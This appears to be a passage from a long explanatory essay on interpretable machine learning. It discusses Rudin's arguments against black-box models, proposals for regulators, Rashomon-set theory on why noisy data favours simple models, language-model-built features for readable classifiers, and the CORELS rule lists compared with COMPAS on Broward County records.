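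Rudin does not discuss drugs, but her work gives reasons to doubt the comparison. A pill is the same in every hospital, but a model's accuracy can drop when a hospital buys new X-ray equipment. A judge also can't learn from average results what a score leaves out. COMPAS scores don't include the seriousness of the current charge, and judges are supposed to allow for that, but Rudin suspects that many don't know it is left out. Doctors would also have less reason to use a poorly understood drug if an equally effective, better understood one existed, and Rudin thinks an equally accurate interpretable model usually exists for tabular data.

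Babic and Cohen (2023), in *Algorithmic Explainability*, reject explained black boxes and call explainable AI "fool's gold", but they also hold that an interpretable model can be less accurate, in medicine and elsewhere. They would rather people faced that trade-off openly. Their position seems the safer one for anyone who hasn't yet compared the models on their own data.

Finally, some methods look inside the network, so they are not surrogates and the fidelity dilemma does not apply to them. One such method computes a gradient from the network's own weights. Adebayo and colleagues point out that for a model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is just the pair of weights, which is the entire model. In a deep network the gradient is still exact, but it describes only the effect of tiny changes to a single input. Other researchers switch off parts of a network to see what each part contributes.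 Rudin's remaining objection to such methods is that they leave out detail. The husky and the flute show how a map can be computed correctly and still omit almost everything a person would want to know.

### Two proposals for lawmakers

European data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and people often describe it as giving a right to an explanation. Rudin points out that it is unclear whether such an explanation must be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. She proposes two rules that would instead regulate the choice of model.

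Under the stricter rule, nobody could deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. Selling one anyway might count as false advertising. She thinks this could rule out commercial rearrest scores, since by her account a three-rule list predicts as well as COMPAS, and possibly some credit scores. She also warns that applying the rule too broadly could drive companies away from useful work. A regulator would have to define "equally well" by setting the performance measure and the equivalence margin before anyone tests the models.

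The milder rule would let organizations use a black box but require them to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. Buyers could then decide whether the extra accuracy was worth it. No regulator would need to set an accuracy margin, but a seller could make its black box look good by putting little effort into the interpretable model. Rudin expects the fear of criticism to discourage this. That will work only if outsiders can get enough data to build a better interpretable model.

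Guillaud (2026), in *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable*, reports a suggestion by the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril that lawmakers could require interpretable models, at least where they perform as well as black boxes. Kayser-Bril thinks the obstacle is commercial, because nobody will pay for a short list of conditions that people can apply in their heads. To solve this, Rudin proposes paying the developer a lump sum and releasing the model to the public. She expects universities and charitable foundations to do some of the work.

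## Why noisy data let simple models keep up

Rudin's proposed rules would change little unless interpretable models often predict as well as black boxes. She and her collaborators think noise explains why they do, where noise means that people with identical records can have different outcomes.

### Four groups of borrowers

Suppose a lender sorts borrowers into four equal groups with true default rates of 20%, 35%, 60% and 70%, and nothing else in the records helps predict default. A model given all four rates is most accurate when it predicts "no default" for the two safer groups and "default" for the two riskier ones. Its predictions are correct for 80%, 65%, 60% and 70% of the borrowers in those groups, or 68.75% overall, and no model using these records can do better.

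A model with a single yes/no split, between the 35% group and the 60% group, makes exactly the same predictions. It falls behind only on measures that use the order or size of the risks:

| Measure | All four rates | One split |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68.75% | 68.75% |
| Balanced error (average of the error rates among defaulters and non-defaulters) | 31.1% | 31.1% |
| AUC | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Risk given to the safest group | 20% | 27.5% |

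A lender that only accepts or rejects applicants loses nothing by using the split, but one that sets interest rates by risk would overcharge its safest customers.

In practice the lender has to estimate the rates from past borrowers. With 20 borrowers from each group, the 60% group has fewer than 10 defaults in about 13% of samples. A model that treats each group separately then predicts "no default" for that group and loses five points of accuracy. The simpler model's split pools that group with the 70% group, and fewer than half of those 40 borrowers default in only about 2% of samples. So the simpler model can be more accurate on new cases if the analyst has put the split in the right place. With 200 borrowers per group, the separate model makes that mistake in only about 0.2% of samples, and the simpler model's advantage nearly disappears.

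### Why many good models should include a simple one

When many models predict about equally well, some of them may be simple. Breiman called this abundance the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four characters describe the same crime differently. For a class of models F and a margin θ, the Rashomon set is

{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ }

where L(f) is a model's average error on the training data and "best" is the model in F with the lowest error. The Rashomon ratio is the size of this set divided by the size of the whole class.

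The four groups allow 16 yes/no rules, because each group can get either prediction. With the true rates in place of training data and a θ of five points, two rules qualify, the best rule and the one that predicts default only for the 70% group. The ratio is 2/16, and both rules need just one split. If the two safer groups never defaulted and the other two always did, changing the prediction for any group would lower accuracy by 25 points, and only the best rule would qualify.

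Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, proved a general result of this kind. They compare a complex class with a simpler class inside it, such as linear models with any weights and point scores with a few whole-number weights. Their theorem has three further conditions:

- Every model in the complex class's Rashomon set has a simple model within a distance δ, where distance measures how much the two models' outputs differ.
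- The loss is smooth, so models a distance δ apart differ in loss by at most Kδ on any case, for some constant K.
- The Rashomon set is large enough to hold several balls of radius δ that do not overlap. A ball is the set of all models within δ of a central one.

The proof is a packing argument that fits as many of these balls as possible into the Rashomon set without overlap. Each ball contains a simple model, because every center has one within δ. Since the balls do not overlap, these models are all different, so the set contains at least as many simple models as balls. Smoothness ensures that replacing a center with its simple neighbor raises the loss by at most Kδ. The theorem also bounds the gap between the simple models' true error and their training error, and this bound depends on the complexity of only the simple class.

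The theorem depends mostly on the closeness condition. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, consider it reasonable because small trees can approximate deeper ones, and a boosted ensemble is equivalent to one deeper tree. But a model that approximates closely may be far too large to read, even if it belongs to the theorem's simpler class. Semenova, Rudin and Parr list a standard result for models that give one constant prediction to each cell of a fixed grid. With N cells and d features, the bound on the error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), so halving the bound with 10 features takes 1,024 times as many cells.

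The smoothness condition also rules out the most familiar measure, the share of wrong predictions, because a tiny change in a predicted risk can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

To test whether the theory matches practice, Semenova, Rudin and Parr ran logistic regression, greedy decision trees, random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines on 38 public data sets. They estimated each Rashomon ratio by sampling 250,000 trees of depth seven for each split of the data, with θ set to five points. Wherever the ratio was large, the five algorithms scored within about five points of one another. A fair comparison would require closer scores to call this a tie, because users may care about a difference of one or two points.

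Even the largest ratios were tiny, at about one good tree in 10^39. The ratio depends heavily on how many useless models the class contains, and the researchers note that strongly correlated features can make it artificially small. On some data sets with small ratios, the algorithms still had similar scores.

### From noise to simpler models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, tried to explain why Rashomon ratios are often large for records about people. Their explanation has four steps, with different kinds of support:

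| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Noise raises the variance of the loss | Proof for models scored as right or wrong, under several kinds of label noise |
| Higher variance widens the gap between training and test performance | Proof that an upper limit on the gap grows, for a finite class of models |
| Analysts notice the gap and choose a simpler class | Experiments with single trees and boosted trees |
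| The simpler class has a larger Rashomon ratio | Proof for full-grown trees with yes/no features, under assumptions about leaves and features; measurements on 19 data sets |

If a model is wrong about 10% of cases, the variance of its loss is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Flipping a random 20% of the labels raises its error rate to 26% and the variance to 0.19. Higher variance makes training results a less reliable guide to new cases, especially in small samples. The proof covers only the upper limit on the gap between training and test results, so it does not show that the gap itself must grow.

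The researchers simulated the analyst's choice by adding label noise to four real data sets and choosing a tree's depth with cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data. More noise led to shallower trees and, with boosted trees, to smaller ensembles.

In the tree proof, the ratio falls as trees get deeper because bad trees multiply faster than good ones. One assumption is that some features are too weak to produce a good tree by themselves. Another is that in every leaf (endpoint) of every good tree, right predictions outnumber wrong ones by at least θ times the size of the whole data set. Semenova and colleagues consider both assumptions typical in practice. But if θ is 5%, each leaf must hold at least 5% of the data, so a tree can have at most 20 leaves. A full tree of depth five has 32 leaves, so the proof cannot cover it.

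The researchers computed ratios for trees of depth one to seven on 14 data sets, and for linear models with one to four features on six data sets, one of which was also among the 14. The ratio fell as the models became more complex. For ridge regression, a linear method that penalizes large weights, they also proved directly that adding random noise to the features raises the ratio.

A high Rashomon ratio is not enough to show that a simple model matches a black box, because models are in the Rashomon set if they are nearly as good as the best one in their own class. Most one-question trees could be nearly as good as the best one-question tree, yet all be less accurate than a random forest. Cross-validation provides evidence that simplicity doesn't reduce accuracy if the simpler class predicts held-out cases at least as well. The theory explains why this result is likely with noisy data,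 but the analyst still has to run the test.

A newer theorem measures how strongly noise favors simplicity. Boner, Chen and colleagues, in *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, presented it at a 2024 conference. They consider methods that minimize the error rate plus a penalty λ for each unit of size, such as a leaf. If noise flips each label with probability ρ, an error rate of L becomes ρ + (1 − 2ρ)L. Every difference in accuracy between two models therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ρ, while the penalty stays the same. The effect is the same as raising the penalty on the original data from λ to

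λ / (1 − 2ρ)

Suppose λ is one percentage point. Without added noise, a new leaf must remove at least one point of error to be worth including. With 20% of labels flipped, it must remove at least 1.67 points of the original error. When the researchers added noise to recidivism and credit data, the best trees shrank roughly as the formula predicts, and their accuracy on the original test data stayed stable. Boner and colleagues also list trees with 4 to 10 leaves that reach black-box accuracy on eight such data sets.

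The theorem assumes that noise affects all labels equally, and its result is an average over many random draws of noise. The experiments approximated this average by combining 250 noisy copies of each data set, so a tree fitted to one small sample may behave differently. Under the formula, uniform noise never changes which model has the lower true error, so with unlimited data and no penalty on size, a complex model that was best before the noise would still be best after it.

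Rudin told Scallan that simple models do as well as complex ones on noisy data "under very general conditions", because noise makes the two harder to tell apart. But the proofs cover narrower cases, and two models can be hard to tell apart in a small sample even though one is better.

### Where the argument fails

The argument is weakest when there is little noise and the true pattern is complicated. Rudin and colleagues give the example of labels that follow exactly from a complicated function, where few models come close to the best and simple ones are probably not among them. They add that this is why copying a trained black box with a simple model usually reduces accuracy, since the black box's outputs contain no noise.

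In her essay on Breiman, Rudin uses the same distinction to answer what he called the "Occam dilemma", his claim that simplicity and accuracy conflict. She thinks a large Rashomon effect and a trade-off do not generally occur together. Breiman's examples included ozone levels and freeway traffic, which nobody expects to predict almost perfectly, so she thinks simple models should have done well there. She accepts that the effect may be weaker where the input determines the answer, as it usually does in image recognition. She counts additive models and carefully optimized trees as simple, along with linear models, which makes her claim easier to defend. An additive model can, for example, represent a risk that falls with age and then levels off, which a straight line cannot.

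Simple models can sometimes do well even when the data has little noise. Rudin and colleagues point out that nearly any method does well on the standard collection of handwritten digits, because the classes are far apart. This may be an overstatement, since Breiman's random forest made far fewer errors on handwritten digits than a single tree did.

Noisy data does not guarantee that simple models will match complex ones, either. Rudin writes that neural networks have made no progress on noisy problems "because they can't". But in the parole study, boosted trees clearly beat the scoring systems at predicting arrests for fatal violence, which are very hard to predict from prison records.

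By contrast, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove that in their model, every simple prediction function has a more complex alternative that is strictly more efficient and strictly more equitable. The four borrower groups show how simplicity can reduce efficiency. If a debt-counseling program has room for a quarter of the borrowers, the four-rate model can fill it with the 70% group. The split cannot distinguish that group from the 60% group, so on average only 65% of the people it chooses would have defaulted. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also prove that simplification creates an incentive to use people's membership in a disadvantaged group against them.

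Their result is compatible with Rudin's, because "strictly" better may mean only trivially better. An analyst may also fail to learn the more complex function from limited data. Still, the theorem is a good reason to check rankings and effects on different groups before declaring a tie.

Some patterns have no good simple approximation. *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (Bressan, 2024) studies decision trees built from a fixed collection of simple yes/no features and shows that every target pattern falls into exactly one of three cases. In the first, trees cannot approximate the pattern to every desired accuracy. In the second, they can, but there is no general limit on the depth required for a given accuracy. In the third, some fixed depth is enough for any accuracy and any distribution of data, though that depth may still be too great for a person to follow.

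Even when a good simple model exists, it may be hard to find. Searching for the best small tree or point score can be computationally very hard, and the greedy tree method from 1984 rarely finds a member of the Rashomon set. Newer algorithms search much more effectively.

### Checking a data set in advance

Before searching for an interpretable model, an analyst can try to estimate the noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach with the available columns. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, give this formula for AUC:

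best AUC = 1 − E[min{p(1 − q), q(1 − p)}] / (2b(1 − b))

Here p and q are the true risks of two people chosen at random, E is the average over such pairs, and b is the overall event rate. For the four borrower groups, the average is 0.139 and b is 0.4625, which gives a ceiling of 0.72. If a small model scores close to the ceiling, a black box cannot add much.

The true risks are usually unknown. For some tasks, researchers can ask many people to label the same item and use the share who answer "yes" as an estimate. Ushio and colleagues' method also works with distorted probabilities, as long as the distortion mostly preserves their order and some ordinary yes/no labels are available to correct them. But a loan has only one outcome, and it can't be repeated to measure how often the borrower would default.

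Using a model's own predicted risks instead can be badly misleading. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) warns that even perfectly calibrated probabilities can give a substantially wrong ceiling. For example, a model that gives every borrower the average risk of 46.25% is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions imply a best possible accuracy of 53.75%. The one-split model is also calibrated, and putting its two risks into the AUC formula gives a ceiling of 0.69, which the model would wrongly appear to have reached.

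Estimates of the lowest possible error based on ordinary outcomes also have problems. In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) built simulated tasks with known probabilities to check such estimates. On peer review and credit risk, methods that compare each case with its nearest neighbors often overestimated the lowest possible error, even with 4,000 samples. Overestimating it makes a simple model look closer to the best possible than it is.

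The ceiling also depends on which columns the analyst can see. Dai and colleagues made their tasks easier or harder by hiding less or more information. A lender that adds income histories to its records may make default less noisy and give a complex model more patterns to learn. The same outcome may therefore be noisier in one data set than in another.

A more practical check is to run several very different standard algorithms and see whether they score alike. Rudin and colleagues recommend fitting black boxes first to get a baseline, then trying to match it with modern interpretable methods. They compared seven methods, including boosted trees, a neural network and logistic regression, on loan-applicant data from the credit-scoring company FICO. Six had average test AUCs between 0.789 and 0.806, with an interpretable two-layer additive model scoring highest. The seventh, a random forest,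 scored 0.757.

The analyst should also check that the models really differ, because if five algorithms all found the same model, their results would reveal little about the size of the Rashomon set. Semenova, Rudin and Parr suggest counting the cases on which each pair of models disagrees. Relying on different features is another sign that models differ. In the FICO comparison, scrambling an outside credit rating raised the boosted trees' loss by 18% but the additive model's by only 1%.

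When different models score similarly, an analyst has good reason to search for an interpretable model that matches them, though one may not exist. If the black box is clearly ahead, the analyst can refit it on a quarter, half and all of the training records. A lead that grows with the number of records suggests that the data can support more complexity than the simple models allow.

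## Why it matters whether the inputs already mean something

The usual case for simple models depends on meaningful features as well as noise. Rudin limits her claim to data with "naturally meaningful features", and much of that meaning comes from people who built the features during the analysis. A short model needs someone to have built useful features first. Without them, a black box may be more accurate because it learns something like the missing features itself.

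### Two switches and one light

Suppose a stairway has a switch at the top and another at the bottom, and the light is on when exactly one switch is up.

| Top switch | Bottom switch | Exactly one up? | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | Down | No | Off |
| Up | Down | Yes | On |
| Down | Up | Yes | On |
| Up | Up | No | Off |

If the four combinations are equally common, either switch alone is useless for predicting the light. An additive model gives *a* points when the top switch is up and *b* points when the bottom one is. The two lit cases score *a* and *b*, and the two unlit cases score 0 and *a* + *b*. Whatever the points are, every correctly ordered pair of cases comes with a wrongly ordered one, so the AUC is always exactly 0.5. Logistic regression gives all four cases a 50% chance and is right half the time. (Someone could get three cases right by predicting "on" whenever either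 switch is up, but no additive rule gets all four.)

With a third column for "exactly one up", an additive model needs only one weight to reach 100% accuracy. But that column is the answer, so whoever added it had solved the problem before fitting the model.

Some interpretable models can handle two switches using only the raw switch positions. A tree with four leaves works, as does a GAM with a two-feature term, although a greedy tree method may stop before its first split because neither switch alone improves its predictions. These models fail on larger versions. If ten switches control the light and it is on when an odd number are up, a tree needs 1,024 leaves, although a single column for "odd number up" would still be enough.

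### Why a pixel is like a switch

In a black-and-white image, two neighboring pixels form an edge when exactly one of them is dark. Finding edges therefore means solving the two-switch problem for each pair of neighboring pixels. A dark pixel by itself could belong to a pupil, a tire or a shadow.

A pixel's role also changes when the object moves. If a model learns a weight for the pixel where a cat's ear usually appears, that weight applies to the background when the cat sits a little further left. An age column doesn't have this problem, because 23 means the same thing in every row. *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) points out that swapping two columns of a table loses no information, whereas pixels and words depend on their order and their neighbors. Words depend less on context than pixels do. "Refund" is informative by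 itself, but "good" means something else after "not".

The standard images of handwritten digits are easier to classify than most images, partly because their makers scaled and centered each digit, so a given pixel plays a similar role across images. With ordinary photographs, a network has to build edges and shapes from the pixels. Researchers can make the network identify named concepts before it gives an answer, or give a game-playing program the positions of objects instead of the screen, but a person or a program still has to produce those concepts and positions.

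### Scrambling the columns

Experiments on tabular data show that meaningful columns can help learning algorithms, not only human readers. In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) assembled 45 data sets on which tree ensembles generally beat the neural networks of the time, then altered the tables to find out why.

One alteration was a random rotation, which replaces each column with a weighted mixture of all of them. Rotating two columns by 45 degrees, for example, turns age and arrests into (age + arrests)/√2 and (arrests − age)/√2. The rotation loses no information, since anyone who knows it can undo it, but neither new column is a quantity anyone would ask about. After random rotations, the neural networks beat the tree ensembles, reversing the earlier ranking. The trees did worse because they split on one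 column at a time. One of the networks, a ResNet, was unaffected because its training treats every rotation of the data alike.

Insensitivity to rotation is a handicap when many columns are useless. Removing uninformative columns narrowed the gap between the simpler neural networks and the trees, and adding columns of random noise widened it. Grinsztajn and colleagues explain this by citing a 2004 proof by Andrew Ng that, in the worst case, such a method needs a number of training examples that grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant columns. The method has to recover the original columns before it can identify the irrelevant ones.

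Both kinds of model in this comparison were black boxes. Small trees and rule lists also use columns one at a time, so rotation should hurt them too, but the study did not test them. It also left out any table on which logistic regression came within 5% of both a neural network and boosted trees. This sensibly avoided easy problems, but it removed many of the tables where a simple model matches black boxes, so the benchmark cannot show how common such ties are.

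Later work has kept this explanation but found exceptions to the ranking. *Back To The Roots* (2023) applied the rotation and noise-column tests to boosted trees and neural networks that search for anomalies in physics data. Seet and colleagues report that boosted trees still generally beat deep networks on tabular data, although some hybrids of the two now do better but are harder to interpret.

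Column names can matter as well. Conventional algorithms don't use them, but a language model can use what it has learned about "age" or "income". In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026) had a language model write classification rules for eight tables. Errors rose when they replaced the column names with arbitrary identifiers, which they took as evidence that the model had been using background knowledge.

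### Asking a language model for the columns

One way to give a simple model meaningful inputs from text is to have a language model turn each document into a row of named features. In *CHiLL* (McInerney and van de Meent, 2023), an early version of this approach, experts wrote questions and a language model answered them from patients' notes. Linear models using those answers as features did about as well as those using reference features.

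Newer systems also get the language model to write the questions. The method that Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026) describe in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* has four steps:

1. The language model looks at some labeled examples and proposes ten yes/no questions, such as whether a news story contains sports terms.
2. It answers all ten for every text, which gives a row of zeros and ones.
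3. Logistic regression learns how much weight each answer should have.
4. The language model receives a list of the mistakes and of the questions that made no difference, and it proposes replacements. The program keeps the new set only if accuracy in cross-validation improves.

Finding good questions is hard. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) describes a test on 200 generated cover letters that varied in 16 relevant qualities, such as years of experience. A strong language model that read all the letters at once found 13 of the 16. The paper's method found all 16. A language model compared two letters at a time and named the differences, then a statistical model combined the comparisons and corrected for any tendency to prefer whichever letter came first. This cost $3.45, compared with $0.26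 for having the model read all the letters at once.

Arnaudo and colleagues also used the method to pick the persuasive reply from a pair on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people mark the replies that changed their minds. In *Predicting Postpartum Hemorrhage Using Clinical Features Extracted With Large Language Models* (2025), Woo, Zighelboim and colleagues tried to predict heavy bleeding after childbirth from hospital records made before labor. They chose the features themselves, had a language model find them in the notes, and combined them with the hospital's existing data columns.

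| Task | Named features, then a separate classifier | Language model predicting directly | Was the language model trained on the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topic, four classes (Butler and colleagues) | 81.3% | 89.7% | No |
| Emotion, seven classes (Butler and colleagues) | 41.0% | 38.7% | No |
| Credit risk (Butler and colleagues) | 69.0% | 50.7% | No |
| Persuasive reply (Arnaudo and colleagues) | 62.1% | 56.9% | No |
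| Bleeding after childbirth (Woo and colleagues) | AUC 0.76–0.78 | AUC 0.79–0.80 | Yes |

The difference in training, shown in the last column, explains much of the pattern. In the three tasks where named features came out ahead, the classifier had learned from labeled examples and the language model had not. In the credit task, the language model called 77% to 85% of applicants risky, regardless of their records. The lead on emotions is also small, given test sets of only 100 comments.

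The credit result looks even weaker when compared with a model trained on the original table. The FICO data already had 23 named columns, which Butler and colleagues wrote out as text. Rudin and colleagues got 73.1% from logistic regression on the original columns, though they trained on far more records.

The childbirth study is the fairest test. Woo and colleagues trained both kinds of model on 15,399 deliveries from 2016 to 2019 and tested them on 4,593 later ones. Using only the hospital's existing columns gave an AUC of 0.65 to 0.71. Adding features from the notes closed most of the gap to the trained language model, but the remaining difference was statistically significant. The gap was wider in cross-validation on the earlier deliveries. For bleeding serious enough to need treatment, the language model scored 0.844 and logistic regression 0.794.

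On persuasion, a trained black box offered no clear advantage. A classifier using 3,072 unnamed numbers from a text-embedding model scored 61.6%, about the same as the 16 named features. But reply length alone scored 59.3%, and each score was uncertain by about three points either way. Noise seems to have limited every method to a similar score here too.

News topics are much less noisy, and on them ten questions scored more than eight points below even an untrained language model. Richer features can help. *LLM-Guided Semantic Bootstrapping for Interpretable Text Classification with Tsetlin Machines* (2026) used a language model to guide a method that learns readable conditions joined by "and" and "or", and came within 1.65 points of BERT, an older neural language model, on the same news collection.

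Clinical notes can also improve a model that a hospital already uses. In *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024) added four features from notes to a model predicting which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.64, but with only 500 test patients, the confidence interval for the new AUC ran from 0.58 to 0.70. Four clinicians rated the new features 2.5 out of 3 for relevance, higher than features from competing methods.

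### What stays hidden

A person can follow how these systems turn ten answers into a prediction, but not how the language model produced those answers, so the full path from text to prediction is still a black box.

It is a more manageable one, because a person can check an answer without knowing how the language model produced it. Anyone can check a patient's notes for a previous cesarean, while nobody can look up the correct value of the 200th number in an embedding. Woo and colleagues reviewed the extracted features by hand in 100 charts, but checking on a larger scale is laborious. *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues, 2026) needed 11,020 yes/no judgments from people to label 29 conditions in 380 notes. Vague questions are harder to check than specific ones. Two doctors could easily disagree about whether a patient has a "complex medical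 history", which was one of the features in Feng and colleagues' readmission model.

A column may also carry more information than its name suggests, a problem known as leakage. In Feng and colleagues' example, a person asked whether a bird has a gray breast would answer 0 for a blue one. A model that gives graded scores might give 0.2, which carries information about the species unrelated to gray breasts. Some training methods make leakage more likely. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) assigns each concept to a class and sets the concept's training score to zero for any text from another class. If "overpriced" belonged to the negative class, a positive review that complained about the price would still get a zero for it. The column would then partly record whether the review was positive or negative, which it was supposed to help explain.

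Even accurate columns can have confusing weights. In one of Woo and colleagues' logistic regressions, "preexisting diabetes" raised the odds of heavy bleeding by 17%, while "type 2 diabetes" lowered them by 16%. The two overlap, so neither weight means much alone. Another column recorded that the notes already described a high risk of hemorrhage, so the model used a clinician's judgment without the reasons for it.

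Kumar and colleagues avoid some of these problems by having the language model write the rules as computer code. One rule searches a patient's note for a high creatinine value to help decide which medical calculator the case needs. No language model runs when the program makes a prediction, so a person can read the rule, rerun it and get the same result, and a later update to the language model can't silently change the columns. On five spam and review-sentiment tasks, these rules made far fewer errors than the readable models they were compared with. However, text patterns match wording, so they can miss a fact expressed in a way their author did not foresee.

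### Is the cost really the cost of building columns?

All this suggests that interpretable models may lose accuracy only because their data lacks the right columns. That claim is informative only if the columns must be ones that a person can name and check. Otherwise it is trivially true, because anyone can add a column containing the black box's own prediction, and a model with one weight will then match the black box perfectly. With the restriction, the claim implies that a complex model should be no more accurate than a simple one once both have good columns, and that the simple model should match a black box that reads the raw text.

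The evidence on the first point is mixed. Woo and colleagues found no significant difference between logistic regression and boosted trees given the same columns, although boosted trees scored slightly higher in cross-validation for both definitions of heavy bleeding. *Predicting treatment retention in medication for opioid use disorder* found a much larger gap. Adding 13 features from clinical notes to 193 existing ones raised logistic regression's score from about 0.53 to 0.57, but boosted trees reached about 0.65. A better interpretable model might have closed some of that gap, since plain logistic regression can't represent curves or interactions unless someone adds them.

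The evidence supports the second implication less well. In the childbirth study, the trained language model kept a small lead. In *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction*, Barlier and Skrlj (2026) combined named features with word statistics and embeddings. On three public data sets, the full combination beat every smaller subset, so the named features lacked some useful information.

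Building columns therefore accounts for much, but not all, of the accuracy lost to interpretability on text, and perhaps for most of it in the childbirth study. To build its columns, Butler and colleagues' method makes about 5,000 calls to a language model during training and one more for every text it later classifies, so an organization that adopts it to get a readable model still runs a black box on every case.

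### Tables where the cost remains

A simple model can fail even when every column in a table has a clear meaning. Suppose each row lists the suits and ranks of five playing cards, and the task is to recognize a flush, a hand in which all the suits match. The data has no noise, but the suit of any one card doesn't help predict whether the hand is a flush. Grinsztajn and colleagues excluded poker and chess tables because the columns determine the answer exactly, which they considered unlike most real data.

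Anyone who knows poker can fix the table by adding a column for the number of different suits, but it is much harder to think of a few columns that would show who is winning a chess position. Seet and colleagues note that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many features. An analyst could add terms for the combinations, but 20 columns can form 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 15,504 sets of five. If nobody knows which combinations matter, a black box may learn the pattern from enough nearly noise-free data, while the additive model misses it.

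## Fitting rule lists, small trees and scoring systems

An analyst with a table of useful columns still has to find a short model that predicts well from them, and there are far too many candidates to try one by one. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of about 8.4 × 10^18 decision trees of depth four for a table with 20 yes/no columns. Some newer programs can nevertheless find the best model of a given kind and prove that no better one exists.

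### What the search minimizes

Programs usually compare short and long models by the penalized error that Boner and colleagues used in their theorem about noise:

share of training cases predicted wrongly + λ × number of terms

A term is a rule in a rule list, a leaf in a tree or a line on a points card. With a penalty of λ = 0.01 per term, a three-rule list that misclassifies 34% of cases has a penalized error of 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37. A fourth rule must cut the error to 33% or less to be worth adding.

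Greedy methods never revise an earlier question, and they do not search for the model with the lowest penalized error. Rudin complains that they may use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. If a greedy tree predicts badly, the analyst can't tell whether no small tree would predict well or the program missed one that would.

### How bounding makes the search possible

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) describes CORELS, a program that finds the rule list with the lowest penalized error and proves that it is the lowest. A rule list is a series of if–then rules checked in order. The first rule that applies gives the prediction, and a default prediction covers cases that match no rule.

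CORELS builds lists from the top down and keeps the best complete list found so far. Suppose that list has a penalized error of 0.350, with a penalty of λ = 0.01 per rule, and the search reaches a pair of opening rules that already misclassify 33.5% of the training cases. Later rules cannot fix these mistakes, because those cases already have their predictions. Every list that starts with this pair therefore scores at least 0.335 + 0.02 = 0.355, so CORELS can use a step called bounding to discard them all without examining them.

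Other bounds shorten the search further. A rule that applies to less than a fraction λ of the cases can never reduce the error enough to offset its penalty. If two partial lists contain the same rules in a different order, the program needs to extend only the better one. If several people have identical records but different outcomes, any model must be wrong about some of them, which sets a minimum error for every list.

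On the Florida court records discussed below, the lower bound on error from identical records made the biggest difference. Without it, CORELS ran more than 180 times as long and ran out of memory before finishing. So the noise that makes rearrest hard to predict also makes it easier to prove that a short list is the best available.

Angelino and colleagues estimate that checking every list of up to ten rules for these records would take a laptop 21 million years. CORELS took about 36 seconds. The same run would have taken about two weeks on the computers of 1984, when the standard greedy tree method appeared.

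The proof covers only error on the training data and only lists made from the candidate rules that the analyst supplied. If the analyst splits age at 20, 22 and 25, CORELS cannot split it at 23, even if that would be better.

### Three rules against COMPAS

The Florida records are the ones ProPublica collected in Broward County to investigate COMPAS. Angelino and colleagues used 6,907 defendants and predicted whether each would face a new charge within two years, as 46% of them did. They set λ to 0.005 and ran CORELS on ten overlapping training samples. In seven of them it found this list or a close equivalent:

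1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offenses, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offenses, predict a new charge.
4. For everyone else, predict no new charge.

In the other three samples, the list had a fourth rule, which predicted a new charge for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offenses.

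On average, the lists made correct predictions for 66.5% of held-out defendants, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS, counting a medium or high COMPAS score as a prediction of a new charge. Predicting "no new charge" for everyone would be correct for about 54%. With this many defendants, chance alone could move either model's accuracy by about one percentage point, so the half-point difference is not evidence that the lists are better.

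CORELS was again about as accurate as COMPAS when Angelino and colleagues let it use only age and prior offenses. In all ten samples, it found the same two rules, which predict a new charge for anyone with more than three prior offenses and for anyone under 25 with two or three. Angelino and colleagues report that Dressel and Farid (2018) later reached similar accuracy with a logistic regression on age and prior convictions, though using that model requires a calculator.

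The researchers conclude that the value COMPAS adds is unclear. That seems fair for Broward County, but the test favored the rule lists. CORELS learned from the county's own records, whereas experts had designed COMPAS without fitting it to those records. A list that works in Broward might do worse in another county. The comparison also reduced the ten levels of COMPAS to a yes or no, so it cannot show which model ranks defendants better. A new charge is an imperfect measure of a new crime, because it depends partly on whom the police arrest.

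The records cannot settle the argument over racial bias either. The rule lists do not use race, but like COMPAS, they wrongly flagged Black defendants much more often than white defendants. Angelino and colleagues point to criminal history and age as explanations for this difference. Black defendants in these records averaged 4.4 past crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants.

Random forests, boosting and several other methods showed no statistically significant difference from CORELS, but this comparison also calls for some caution because the researchers left most of those methods on their default settings. The 1984 greedy tree method did about as well too. On these data, then, the exhaustive search added little or no accuracy and was mainly useful for proving that the list was the best of its kind.

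### A points card that gives a risk

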